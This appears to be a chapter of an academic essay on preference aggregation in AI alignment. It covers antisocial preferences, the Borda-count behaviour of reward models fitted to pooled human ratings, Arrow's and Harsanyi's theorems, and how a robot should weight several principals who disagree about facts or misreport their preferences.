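The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that a utilitarian should ignore antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, we give weight to other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

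The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what people get themselves, from external preferences, about what others get, and objected to counting external preferences even when they are kind. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their support, each swimmer benefits from the non-swimmers' preferences as well as his own.

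In the two-person model, Harsanyi's view roughly amounts to setting negative coefficients to zero, and Dworkin's to setting all coefficients to zero. The table shows the resulting weight of the second person's well-being in the sum when c₂₁ = 0, where the first person's weight is 1.

| First person's feelings about the second | Count everything | Ignore antisocial preferences | Ignore external preferences |
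|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about him (c₁₂ = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Envies him (c₁₂ = −0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Hates him (c₁₂ = −1.5) | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Ignoring only antisocial preferences protects people from envy and hatred but still gives popular people an advantage. Ignoring every external preference removes both effects but overrides what people want. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied to Dworkin that leaving out the non-swimmers' support would undercount them, since each has a preference of their own like everyone else.

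An example from Heifetz and colleagues shows how this can leave both people worse off. Romeo and Juliet share two portions of spaghetti, and each one's own well-being is the square root of the amount they eat. Romeo cares a great deal about Juliet (a coefficient of 2), and she cares a little about him (a coefficient of 1/4). An assistant that considers only w₁ + w₂ will give them one portion each, for utilities of 6 and 2.5. Giving Romeo about 0.3 portions and Juliet 1.7 would raise their utilities to about 6.3 and 2.9. Both prefer this unequal split, but the assistant rejects it because w₁ + w₂ leaves out how much they care about each other.

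Overriding people's preferences is easier to defend when those preferences are hostile, because satisfying them would harm someone else. In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses a similar two-person model and agrees with Harsanyi that enjoyment of others' suffering should not count. But he points out that envy, and pride in being better off than others, are much more common than sadism and work the same way mathematically. An assistant that ignored them would ignore much of what ordinary people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list antisocial preferences among the problems that proponents of preference-based alignment themselves acknowledge, and think that solving these problems means no longer treating preferences as basic.

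Any such filter also needs to separate a person's own well-being from her feelings about others. The restaurant example showed that behaviour may not reveal the difference, and sometimes the line itself is unclear. If a mother can't sleep because her son is ill, her lost sleep seems to be part of her own well-being, even though her concern for him caused it. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried something like a filter in their kitchen. They inferred the chefs' intrinsic rewards from hostile behaviour, then built a partner that used those rewards with whatever level of altruism they chose. They warn that when the estimates mix intrinsic rewards with hostility, a partner designed to be altruistic can turn out to be an adversary.

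An assistant with one principal may only need to limit what it does to other people, without judging the principal's motives. Suppose she wants a pay rise mainly to earn more than her brother. The assistant can help her prepare for the negotiation, which harms him only through his own envy, but refuse to sabotage his career. To do this, it needs to know what would harm him, but it doesn't need to separate her envy from her wish for money.

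## Feedback from many people treated as one person's

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually collect them from many people, but then model the ratings statistically as if they came from a single principal. This is the fifth of the six assumptions.

Suppose m people compare pairs of responses. Record k in the data contains a prompt xₖ, the response yₖ⁺ that the rater chose and the response yₖ⁻ that she rejected. The usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, written here with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ):

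P(D | θ) = Π σ(r(xₖ, yₖ⁺; θ) − r(xₖ, yₖ⁻; θ)), with the product running over every record k.

The model uses a single parameter θ for all raters, so it treats all disagreement among them as noise. A model that distinguished between raters would give each rater i a separate parameter θᵢ.

If 70% of labels favour one response over another, and we fit that pair alone, the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every rater picks that response 70% of the time, or 70% of raters always pick it and 30% never do. The more popular response is slightly better for everyone in the first case, but in the second it is wrong for the same 30% of people every time.

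Pooled comparisons therefore yield a score that depends on who supplied the labels and how the developer fitted them. As Rawat (2026) argues in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, this is not a neutral "human preference". A rater who supplies ten times as many labels as another has ten times the weight. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

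### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when feedback is pooled this way and there is "hidden context", the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who she is, what day it is or which instructions she received. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival she ranks below that candidate.

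Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

A majority of 55 prefers A to both B and C, but B has the highest Borda count, so it gets the highest reward.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these raters gives rewards of about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The model then predicts that raters will choose B over A 63% of the time, although only 45% of them prefer B. The reason is that at the best fit, each response's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins:

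Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), with both sums running over the other responses b,

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. A's actual win rates are 0.55 and 0.55, and its fitted ones are 0.37 and 0.73. Both pairs add up to 1.10. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted wins, so the responses with the most wins overall end up with the highest rewards.

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random. The hidden context must have the same distribution for every pair, and the model must be free to give each response any reward. (A small penalty on large rewards guarantees that a best fit exists, and doesn't affect the ranking.)

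Changing how the developer collects or prepares labels can change the winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a June 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, gives a version of the theorem in which responses may appear with unequal frequency. This version scores each response by how often it beats a rival drawn from the process that generated the candidates. If that process hardly ever produces C, A wins. The survey also notes that many prominent systems replace the labels for each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting. This leads to the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats by majority, and A wins again.

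B's victory is not obviously a mistake, since every rater ranks B first or second, while 45% put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses, and mention the standard complaint that it can favour bland ones.

Training the chatbot then enlarges small differences in reward. In the standard setup, the ideal chatbot gives response y with probability proportional to

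π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y))

where π₀ is the chatbot before this training and k sets how hard the training pushes. If π₀ is equally likely to give A and B, and k = 10, the trained chatbot gives B about 200 times as often as A, so the favourite response of 55% of the raters almost disappears.

### Strong preferences held by a few

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 0.1 for each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, and raises it by 5 for each of the remaining 20%. Including it raises average utility by 0.92. But 80% of the labels are for leaving it out, so the pooled model learns to do that.

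The Borda count uses each person's ranking and ignores how strongly she feels. This can also be an advantage, because a rule that responded to intensity might favor a few people with extreme preferences.

A better way of fitting the same labels wouldn't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any deterministic algorithm that learns from anonymous comparisons, there is some population whose average utilities it ranks wrongly, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose 55 of the 100 raters value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other 45 value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. B then averages 0.945 and A averages 0.55. If the 55 value B at 0.1 instead, B's average falls to 0.505, below A's. Every rater's ranking stays the same, so an algorithm can't tell the two cases apart from labels that follow those rankings.

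### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible utilities in place of a single number. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, not uncertainty from having too little data, so it needn't shrink as labels accumulate.

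A developer can use the spread to avoid divisive responses by ranking all responses on a low quantile, such as the score that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. A response with mean 2 and standard deviation 3 has a 1% quantile of about −5, while one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has one of about −0.2, so the second ranks higher despite its lower mean.

They tested this in 2023 on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The objective was meant to be the hidden context, but it could be inferred from the prompts, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the other objective. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters 63% of the time when it used the same objective as they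 had.

They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a harmful answer). Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
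| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning distributions improved results on jailbreaks only when the researchers also ranked responses by the low quantile. The method did detect the mixture of objectives. In the version that used normal distributions, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in utility when the model learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness labels, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone.

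This is good evidence that combining two objectives in one reward model can make it favour harmful answers. It is weaker evidence about disagreement between people, because the researchers created the conflict themselves. They also tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them. Avoiding divisive responses is a good policy for jailbreaks, but it could be the wrong one in the Pell Grant case, where some students need the divisive information.

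### Two conditions with the same name

Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) studies rules that combine several people's rankings into one. His condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the collective ranking of any two options depend only on how each person ranks those two.

The Borda count violates it. Suppose the 45 raters come to dislike C and now rank the responses B, A, C. No rater has changed their mind about A against B, but A now has 155 points to B's 145, so the collective ranking of A and B reverses.

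Luce's condition is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but unlike Arrow's, it concerns one person's odds of choosing between two options. A fitted Bradley–Terry model satisfies Luce's condition even when the pooling that produced the rewards violates Arrow's.

Arrow proved that with at least two people and three options, no rule for turning every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator. The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Majority voting on each pair satisfies it but may not produce a ranking. For example, if a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then a two-thirds majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and another prefers C to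 A.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that no set of rewards can fit such a cycle. To match a pooled probability of 2/3 for each pair, a reward model would have to score A ln 2 above B, B ln 2 above C, and C ln 2 above A. The gaps around a loop must add up to zero, but these add up to 3 ln 2.

Whether a reward model can detect a cycle depends on its representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each response before scoring it. Dong and colleagues split the model's excess loss (how much worse it predicts than somebody who knew the pooled probabilities) into a cost of treating different responses as the same and a cost of cycles. They prove that

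excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²C

Here e is the average squared error from treating different responses as the same. C is a weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability at least ½ + δ, and ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). The bound applies to models whose predictions are no more extreme than the pooled probabilities as seen through the representation. If a richer representation keeps every distinction that a simpler one made, e can't rise, but the contribution from cycles may.

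If the scoring step can take any form, a richer representation never raises the lowest achievable overall loss, because the scoring step can ignore the extra detail. In the three-response cycle, a representation that merges A and C has the same minimum excess loss, about 0.038, as one that separates all three. Dong and colleagues report that in experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. This is presumably due to other limits, such as too little data or a simple scoring step.

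### Unanimous preferences and near-copies

If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response has a higher Borda count, so an unrestricted reward model scores it higher. In practice, reward models must use shared features to score responses that were not in their training data, and Halpern and colleagues explain how this can make a model violate unanimous preferences.

Suppose a model can score answers only by length, multiplying the number of pages by a single weight. Everyone likes a two-page answer best, then a one-page answer, then a ten-page answer. Two of the three pairwise comparisons favour a much shorter answer, and one favours a slightly longer answer. The best-fitting weight is therefore negative, so the model ranks the one-page answer above the two-page answer that everyone prefers.

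Ge and colleagues, whose theorem the survey reports, prove that such failures are possible for a wide class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The failures can occur even when the learner knows every rater's complete preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to richer models. These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often a large reward model makes this mistake.

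Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change which answer wins. Suppose C in the voting example is a paraphrase of B that everybody likes slightly less. Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45. Adding C makes B the winner, although it gives people no new answer to choose. Language models produce many paraphrases, so the reward can depend on how many versions of an answer the developer happened to sample.

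Procaccia and colleagues propose giving each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. They prove that adding a close enough copy of a response then has little effect on the rewards, provided that the probability of preferring one response to another changes gradually as the responses change. The example violates this condition, because everyone always prefers B to a nearly identical C. If A has a weight of 1/2 and B and C have 1/4 each, B still wins. If raters were equally likely to prefer B to C or C to B, A would win even without the weights. Someone also has to decide how to measure closeness between responses.

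### How much average utility pooling can lose

Comparisons can't always identify the best response, so researchers ask how bad the chosen one might be. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case consistent with the labels.

For example, suppose 51% of people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everybody always picks the response they prefer, A wins with an average utility of 0.0051. B's average utility is 0.49, about 96 times as high, and this ratio grows without limit as the majority's preference for A becomes weaker.

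Labels from noisy raters reveal more about how strongly people feel. If each rater follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 5, the 51%, who are nearly indifferent, pick A only 51.25% of the time, while the 49% pick B over 99% of the time. B then receives about 74% of the labels and wins. Pooling treats disagreement as noise, but that noise can carry this information.

Halpern and colleagues report three bounds proved by Gölz and colleagues, who assume that all raters follow the Boltzmann formula with the same β:

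- With at least three responses, pooled reward learning has a worst-case distortion that grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². This is for a chatbot trained without the usual penalty for moving away from π₀.
- If each rater supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about β/2.
- A rule called the maximal lottery achieves about β/2.

The figures β and β/2 are approximations for large β, so they mean little when β is near 1. They also describe worst cases, so a rule with a poor guarantee may still do well with ordinary raters.

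Asking each person for more than one comparison helps. With only one each, we can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between firm, opposing views, since both produce a 50–50 split. If we ask each person the same question twice, indifferent people will contradict themselves half the time, while people with firm views will repeat their answers. More generally, the survey describes results showing that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences if its structure meets certain conditions.

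### Random winners, worst-off groups and personal models

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses such that people are at least as likely to prefer a response drawn from it as one drawn from any other distribution. In the cycle, it gives each response a probability of 1/3. But it doesn't choose responses in proportion to their support. For the 100 raters, it always picks A, because a majority prefers A to each rival. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole chatbots by training one to do well against any alternative.

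Picking a rater at random and giving her favourite response would produce A 55% of the time and B 45%. A related method fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the pooled probabilities. In the voting example, two models weighted 55% and 45% would reproduce all three probabilities exactly, without sorting the raters into groups first.

Max-min methods focus on whoever does worst. If group g has reward function r_g, they choose the policy π that maximises

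min over g of E[r_g(x, y) | π]

Suppose again that 55 of the 100 raters value A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the other 45 value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The max-min policy gives A about 47% of the time and B about 53%, so each group gets an average value of about 0.53. Group size doesn't affect the policy, so it would be the same with 54 people in one group and one in the other. The result does depend on how the developer defines the groups and puts their rewards on a common scale.

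*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) offers a way to combine total welfare with protection for individuals. In its model, the deployed system chooses between pairs of options, and each person n has a utility that is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θₙ. Let α be the difference in features between the two options. A system with parameters θ has the "impact"

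ψ(θ) = E[α(σ(α·θ) − ½)]

and person n gains θₙ·ψ compared with choosing at random.

Their main theorem is that the possible impacts, including those a system can only approach, form a convex set. Every impact in the interior of that set corresponds to exactly one θ, apart from components that make no difference to the choices the system faces. The developer can therefore maximise a weighted sum of everyone's gains while limiting how much any person loses, and each limit is a linear constraint on ψ. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case.

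To see how this differs from pooling, suppose three people gain 1 unit from the first of two options and a fourth loses 5. The average is −0.5, so the system that maximises total utility picks the second option. But if the four label the pair by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the first option gets 55% of the labels. The theorem requires the developer to know each person's weights on a common scale, which anonymous comparisons don't provide. It also requires everyone's utility to be linear in the features, though adding features can help with this.

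Personal reward models avoid the need for a compromise when each user gets a separate answer. Few people supply enough labels to train a whole model, so developers combine shared components:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁r₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_K r_K(x, y)

Everyone's labels help train the components r₁ to r_K, and a few labels from person i can then set her weights. Halpern and colleagues warn that such models may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. The models also can't determine what a system should do when one decision affects everyone.

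### The case for pooling

Pooling makes better use of scarce labels. Suppose 1,000 people each supply 10 labels about the same pair, and 70% of all the labels favour one response. The pooled estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point. An estimate from one person's 10 labels would have a standard error of about 14 points if she picked that response 70% of the time. Shared components make individual estimates more precise, but only if a few components can describe how people differ.

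Pooling can also find the response with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Independence and a shared distribution are plausible when raters make unrelated slips in judging which of two summaries is more accurate. They don't both hold when one response is far more divisive than the others, like the one about the Pell Grant, or when a rater who dislikes jargon marks down every response that contains it.

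A developer can train a pooled model without knowing who gave which feedback. Collecting two comparisons per person requires a record that links the two, and personal models require a profile of each user. The developer can replace names with random numbers, but a long record of someone's opinions may still identify them.

Finally, a single reward model applies the same standard to everybody, and outsiders can examine and criticise it. That is valuable for questions such as whether a chatbot should help someone make a weapon, where few people would want the answer to depend on the user's tastes. But a single standard doesn't have to follow the Borda count. In the voting example, a developer who wants one answer for everybody can choose A by majority or B by Borda count, and tell the raters which rule it used.

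## One assistant serving several principals

Even perfect knowledge of Alice's and Bob's utility functions doesn't determine what a robot they share should do when they want different things. The robot also needs a social welfare function, a rule that combines several people's utilities into one score. Developers who pool ratings adopt such a rule, roughly the Borda count, without choosing it, but a designer who knows that the principals differ has to pick one. She also has to decide how to compare their utilities, whose beliefs about the world the robot should act on, and which people it serves. And the robot has to learn from people who may gain by misleading it.

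### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi, whose views on antisocial preferences came up earlier, published a theorem in 1955 that narrows the choice to weighted sums. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises. Applied to an assistant, they are:

- Each person's ranking of gambles meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so that person has a utility function uᵢ.
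- The assistant's own ranking of gambles meets the same conditions.
- Ex ante Pareto: if everyone likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B, the assistant ranks A at least as high as B. If somebody also strictly prefers A, so does the assistant. ("Ex ante" means that people judge the gambles before they know the result.)

It follows that the assistant ranks gambles by the expected value of

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

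for some fixed positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from. Here is a simplified version of their argument. Suppose Alice cares only about her coffee and Bob only about his toast, and set V to 0 when neither gets anything. Compare two gambles on a fair coin:

- Heads, coffee for Alice and toast for Bob. Tails, nothing for either.
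- Heads, coffee for Alice alone. Tails, toast for Bob alone.

Alice has an even chance of coffee in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of toast, so neither minds which one the assistant picks. By the Pareto condition, the assistant must be indifferent too. Since it goes by expected utility,

½V(coffee, toast) = ½V(coffee, nothing) + ½V(nothing, toast)

so serving both people is worth the sum of serving each alone. When Bob gets nothing either way, the Pareto condition makes the assistant rank gambles over Alice's breakfast as she does. V(coffee, nothing) is therefore her utility for coffee times a constant, which is her weight, and the same goes for Bob. The general theorem also covers people who care about each other's breakfasts, so the double counting of popular people that we saw earlier can happen here too.

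People who value equality for its own sake may reject the Pareto condition, as Greaves notes. In the first gamble, Alice and Bob always fare alike, while in the second, one of them always goes without, so an egalitarian might prefer the first even though neither Alice nor Bob does. Others doubt the second premise. Suppose only one cup of coffee is left, and it is worth the same to Alice and Bob. With equal weights, V is the same whether the robot hands the cup to Alice or tosses a coin, yet many people think tossing a coin is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967.

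### Comparing Alice's utility with Bob's

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't specify them. The unit of each person's utility function is arbitrary, so we can multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten without changing the preferences they represent. But this can change which option has the highest sum. Suppose Alice scores one film at 1 and another at 0, while Bob scores them at 0 and 0.9. The unweighted sum is higher for Alice's film, by 1 to 0.9. After we multiply Bob's utilities by ten, it is higher for his, by 9 to 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can always choose units that make every weight equal to 1. Setting Bob's unit is therefore equivalent to setting his weight, and we can't determine either by observing what he chooses.

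A common fix is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. The two films then tie. But suppose someone suggests a third film, which Alice finds middling and Bob detests. It falls ten times as far below Bob's favourite as Alice's film does, so Bob now scores his favourite at 1, Alice's at 0.9 and the third at 0. Alice still scores her favourite at 1 and Bob's at 0. Alice's film therefore wins by 1.9 to 1, although neither of them feels any differently about the first two films.

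The philosopher Jake Nebel, commenting on an online overview of the theorem, describes a proposal by John Broome that works in the other direction. We already judge whether a particular benefit to one person counts for more than a particular benefit to another. If those judgements satisfy Harsanyi's premises, they imply a set of units, which gives us the comparison. A robot could infer the weights this way, but somebody would have to make the judgements first.

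There is also a dispute about what the sum measures. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount how the economist Amartya Sen came to criticise Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces Sen's criticism to the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory only represents a ranking, whereas a utilitarian needs amounts that can be added up. Suppose Alice would be equally happy with half a cake or a two-thirds chance of a whole one. We can give her utilities of 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for a whole. The second half adds only 10, which could be because it does her less good than the first or because she dislikes risk.

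Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory offered one, so Harsanyi didn't confuse two quantities. That is a reasonable defence of how Harsanyi measured utility within one person's life. But Greaves deliberately leaves aside comparisons between people, which a designer can't avoid.

### When the principals disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights no longer work when people's beliefs differ.

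Suppose Alice thinks a coin will land heads with probability 0.9, and Bob thinks the probability is 0.1. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to revise their view. After the toss, their robot will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 1 and half a cake at 0.5. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice on heads and to Bob on tails, each expects a value of 0.9. Both therefore prefer this plan, which is in effect a bet between them, to an even split, although neither cares about the coin itself.

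A robot that waits for the toss and then adds up their utilities with equal weights gets the same total for every division, so it might settle the bet correctly by luck. Critch and Russell rule this out by using the utilities above, 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one. (In their version, Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of the cake.) Each of them now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, against 20 from an even split. But the robot with equal weights always splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. If Alice has more than two thirds of the total weight, it always gives her the whole cake, and if she has less than one third, it always gives Bob the whole cake. Whatever fixed weights we choose, and however the robot breaks ties at exactly one third or two thirds, at least one of them expects less than the 27 they would have expected from the bet.

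To find the right rule, we have to consider the robot's whole policy before the toss. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. The robot can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum

w_A · E_A[U_A] + w_B · E_B[U_B]

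where E_A uses Alice's probabilities and E_B uses Bob's. If o is what the robot observes, we can split this sum by observation:

The weighted sum over every o is Σ_o ( w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[U_A | o] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[U_B | o] ).

The robot decides separately what to do after each observation, so it maximises each term separately. After it sees o, it acts as if the weights were

w_A · P_A(o) and w_B · P_B(o)

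Each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they assigned to what happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the coin lands heads, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If they had agreed about the coin, both weights would have been multiplied by the same number, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case. Over a longer period, P_A(o) becomes the probability Alice assigned to the whole sequence of observations, given the robot's actions.

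The rule has the same form as Bayesian updating. The robot acts as if it had a single hidden principal, who is either Alice in a world that works as she believes, or Bob in a world that works as he believes. A coin toss then serves as evidence about whose utility function to maximise. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that this hidden principal is a fiction, and that treating facts as evidence about values in this way is often considered a mistake.

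Mild disagreements can shift the weights a lot. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, she thinks a coin lands heads 60% of the time, he thinks 40%, and neither will change their mind. Each head multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the ratio is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, and the robot has practically stopped serving Bob. The shift is much smaller if Bob starts out giving even a 1% chance that Alice is right about the coin. His probability for any sequence of tosses is then at least 1% of hers, so the ratio can't rise above 100 to 1.

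### Whether the worse forecaster should lose influence

Alice and Bob agree to the rule beforehand, and each expects to gain from it. Critch argues that if they refuse, they give up something they both want. He and Russell are thinking partly of countries that could share a powerful AI system or race to build their own. A shared system is more attractive if each country, judging by its own beliefs, expects it to do well.

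However, Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong. Someone who knows that the coin is fair will see that each can expect 15 from the bet and 20 from an even split. If we put their utilities on a common scale, the bet yields 30 in total however the coin lands, while the split yields 40. Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve no such deference. When people have different beliefs, the Pareto condition defers to those beliefs as well as to their tastes.

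The loser's penalty can also be unrelated to the bet. If the robot uses one set of weights for everything it does, Bob's mistake about a coin reduces his say over his meals and his medicine. In a household, the worst predictors may be the very old and the very young, and few people would think they should count for less. Settling bets this way seems fair between well-informed adults who knew what they were staking, but it is a poor default for people who never agreed to it.

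Critch lists several other gaps in the theory. A robot that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, so the theorem places no limit on how unequal the starting weights can be. It also leaves out what each person could get by walking away, and it assumes that the principals have finished learning from each other. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should want to hear it before they fix the policy, and might give up some weight in exchange. Once the robot has settled a large bet, the loser may want to cancel the arrangement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that these contracts work only if people remain willing to honour them.

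### Principals with a reason to mislead

Critch also warns that people may lie about their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies how people may similarly misreport their preferences. In a multi-principal assistance game, N people each have a private reward function Rᵢ, and one robot tries to maximise a social welfare function of their rewards. This might be the sum of the rewards, which Fickinger and colleagues use, or the reward of whoever does worst.

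In the version they analyse, each person demonstrates one course of action τᵢ, and the robot then chooses its own. If g is the method that turns the demonstrations into the robot's course of action, the players want to maximise

- the robot: R₁(g(τ₁, …, τ_N)) + … + R_N(g(τ₁, …, τ_N))
- person i: Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N))

With one person, the two lines are identical, so she has no reason to deceive the robot. With several people, the lines differ and the game is no longer fully cooperative. Alice still benefits if the robot learns what she wants, but she may benefit more if it overestimates how much she wants it. The coordinator argument that made the standard assistance game tractable also fails, because it requires the players to share one reward.

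The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that a designer can't easily remove this incentive. He called a method straightforward if everybody has a strategy that is at least as good for them as any other, whatever the other people do. His 1973 theorem covers methods that don't involve chance. If such a method is straightforward and has at least three possible outcomes, it is a dictatorship. His 1978 theorem allows chance, and Fickinger and colleagues apply it to robots that learn from demonstrations. It implies that every straightforward method is a lottery over methods of two types:

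- Duple methods, which have only two possible outcomes.
- Unilateral methods, in which one person chooses from a set of lotteries and the others have no say.

One such lottery is to pick a person at random and do what that person likes best. It treats everyone alike and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it misses compromises. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second action has a total value of 0.8, but it is nobody's favourite, so a robot that follows a random person never chooses it and achieves a total of only 0.6.

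Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply if we can rule out enough preferences in advance. For example, if a robot only sets the thermostat, and everybody prefers temperatures nearer to their own ideal, it can pick the median ideal. If three people want 18, 20 and 23 degrees, it picks 20, and the person who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 30. Charging people for the losses they impose on others can also help. Fickinger and colleagues use neither approach, because rewards for real tasks often have several peaks and their robot doesn't exchange money with its users.

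### Exaggerating to a learner that averages

Even where manipulation is possible, it might be too hard to work out in practice. Fickinger and colleagues show that it is easy against feature-matching algorithms, a widely used family of methods. These describe each demonstration by its features, such as the number of minutes spent in the garden, and assume that reward is a weighted sum of features. If the robot fits one set of weights to everybody's demonstrations with the Boltzmann model, then at the best fit its own expected features equal the average of those demonstrated:

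E[φ(robot)] = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N

where φ lists the features of a course of action. A person who wants the robot's features to be f should therefore try to demonstrate N·f minus the total of everyone else's features.

For example, suppose a robot has an hour for chores. Alice wants it to spend 40 minutes in the garden and Bob wants 20. If both demonstrate honestly, it spends 30 minutes there. If Bob knows what Alice will show, he should demonstrate 2 × 20 − 40 = 0 minutes, and the robot will spend the 20 minutes he wants. Alice's best reply is to garden for the full hour, which brings the robot back to 30 minutes, the same as if both had been honest. But the demonstrations no longer show what either wants. A robot that later used Alice's demonstration to serve her alone would garden for the whole hour.

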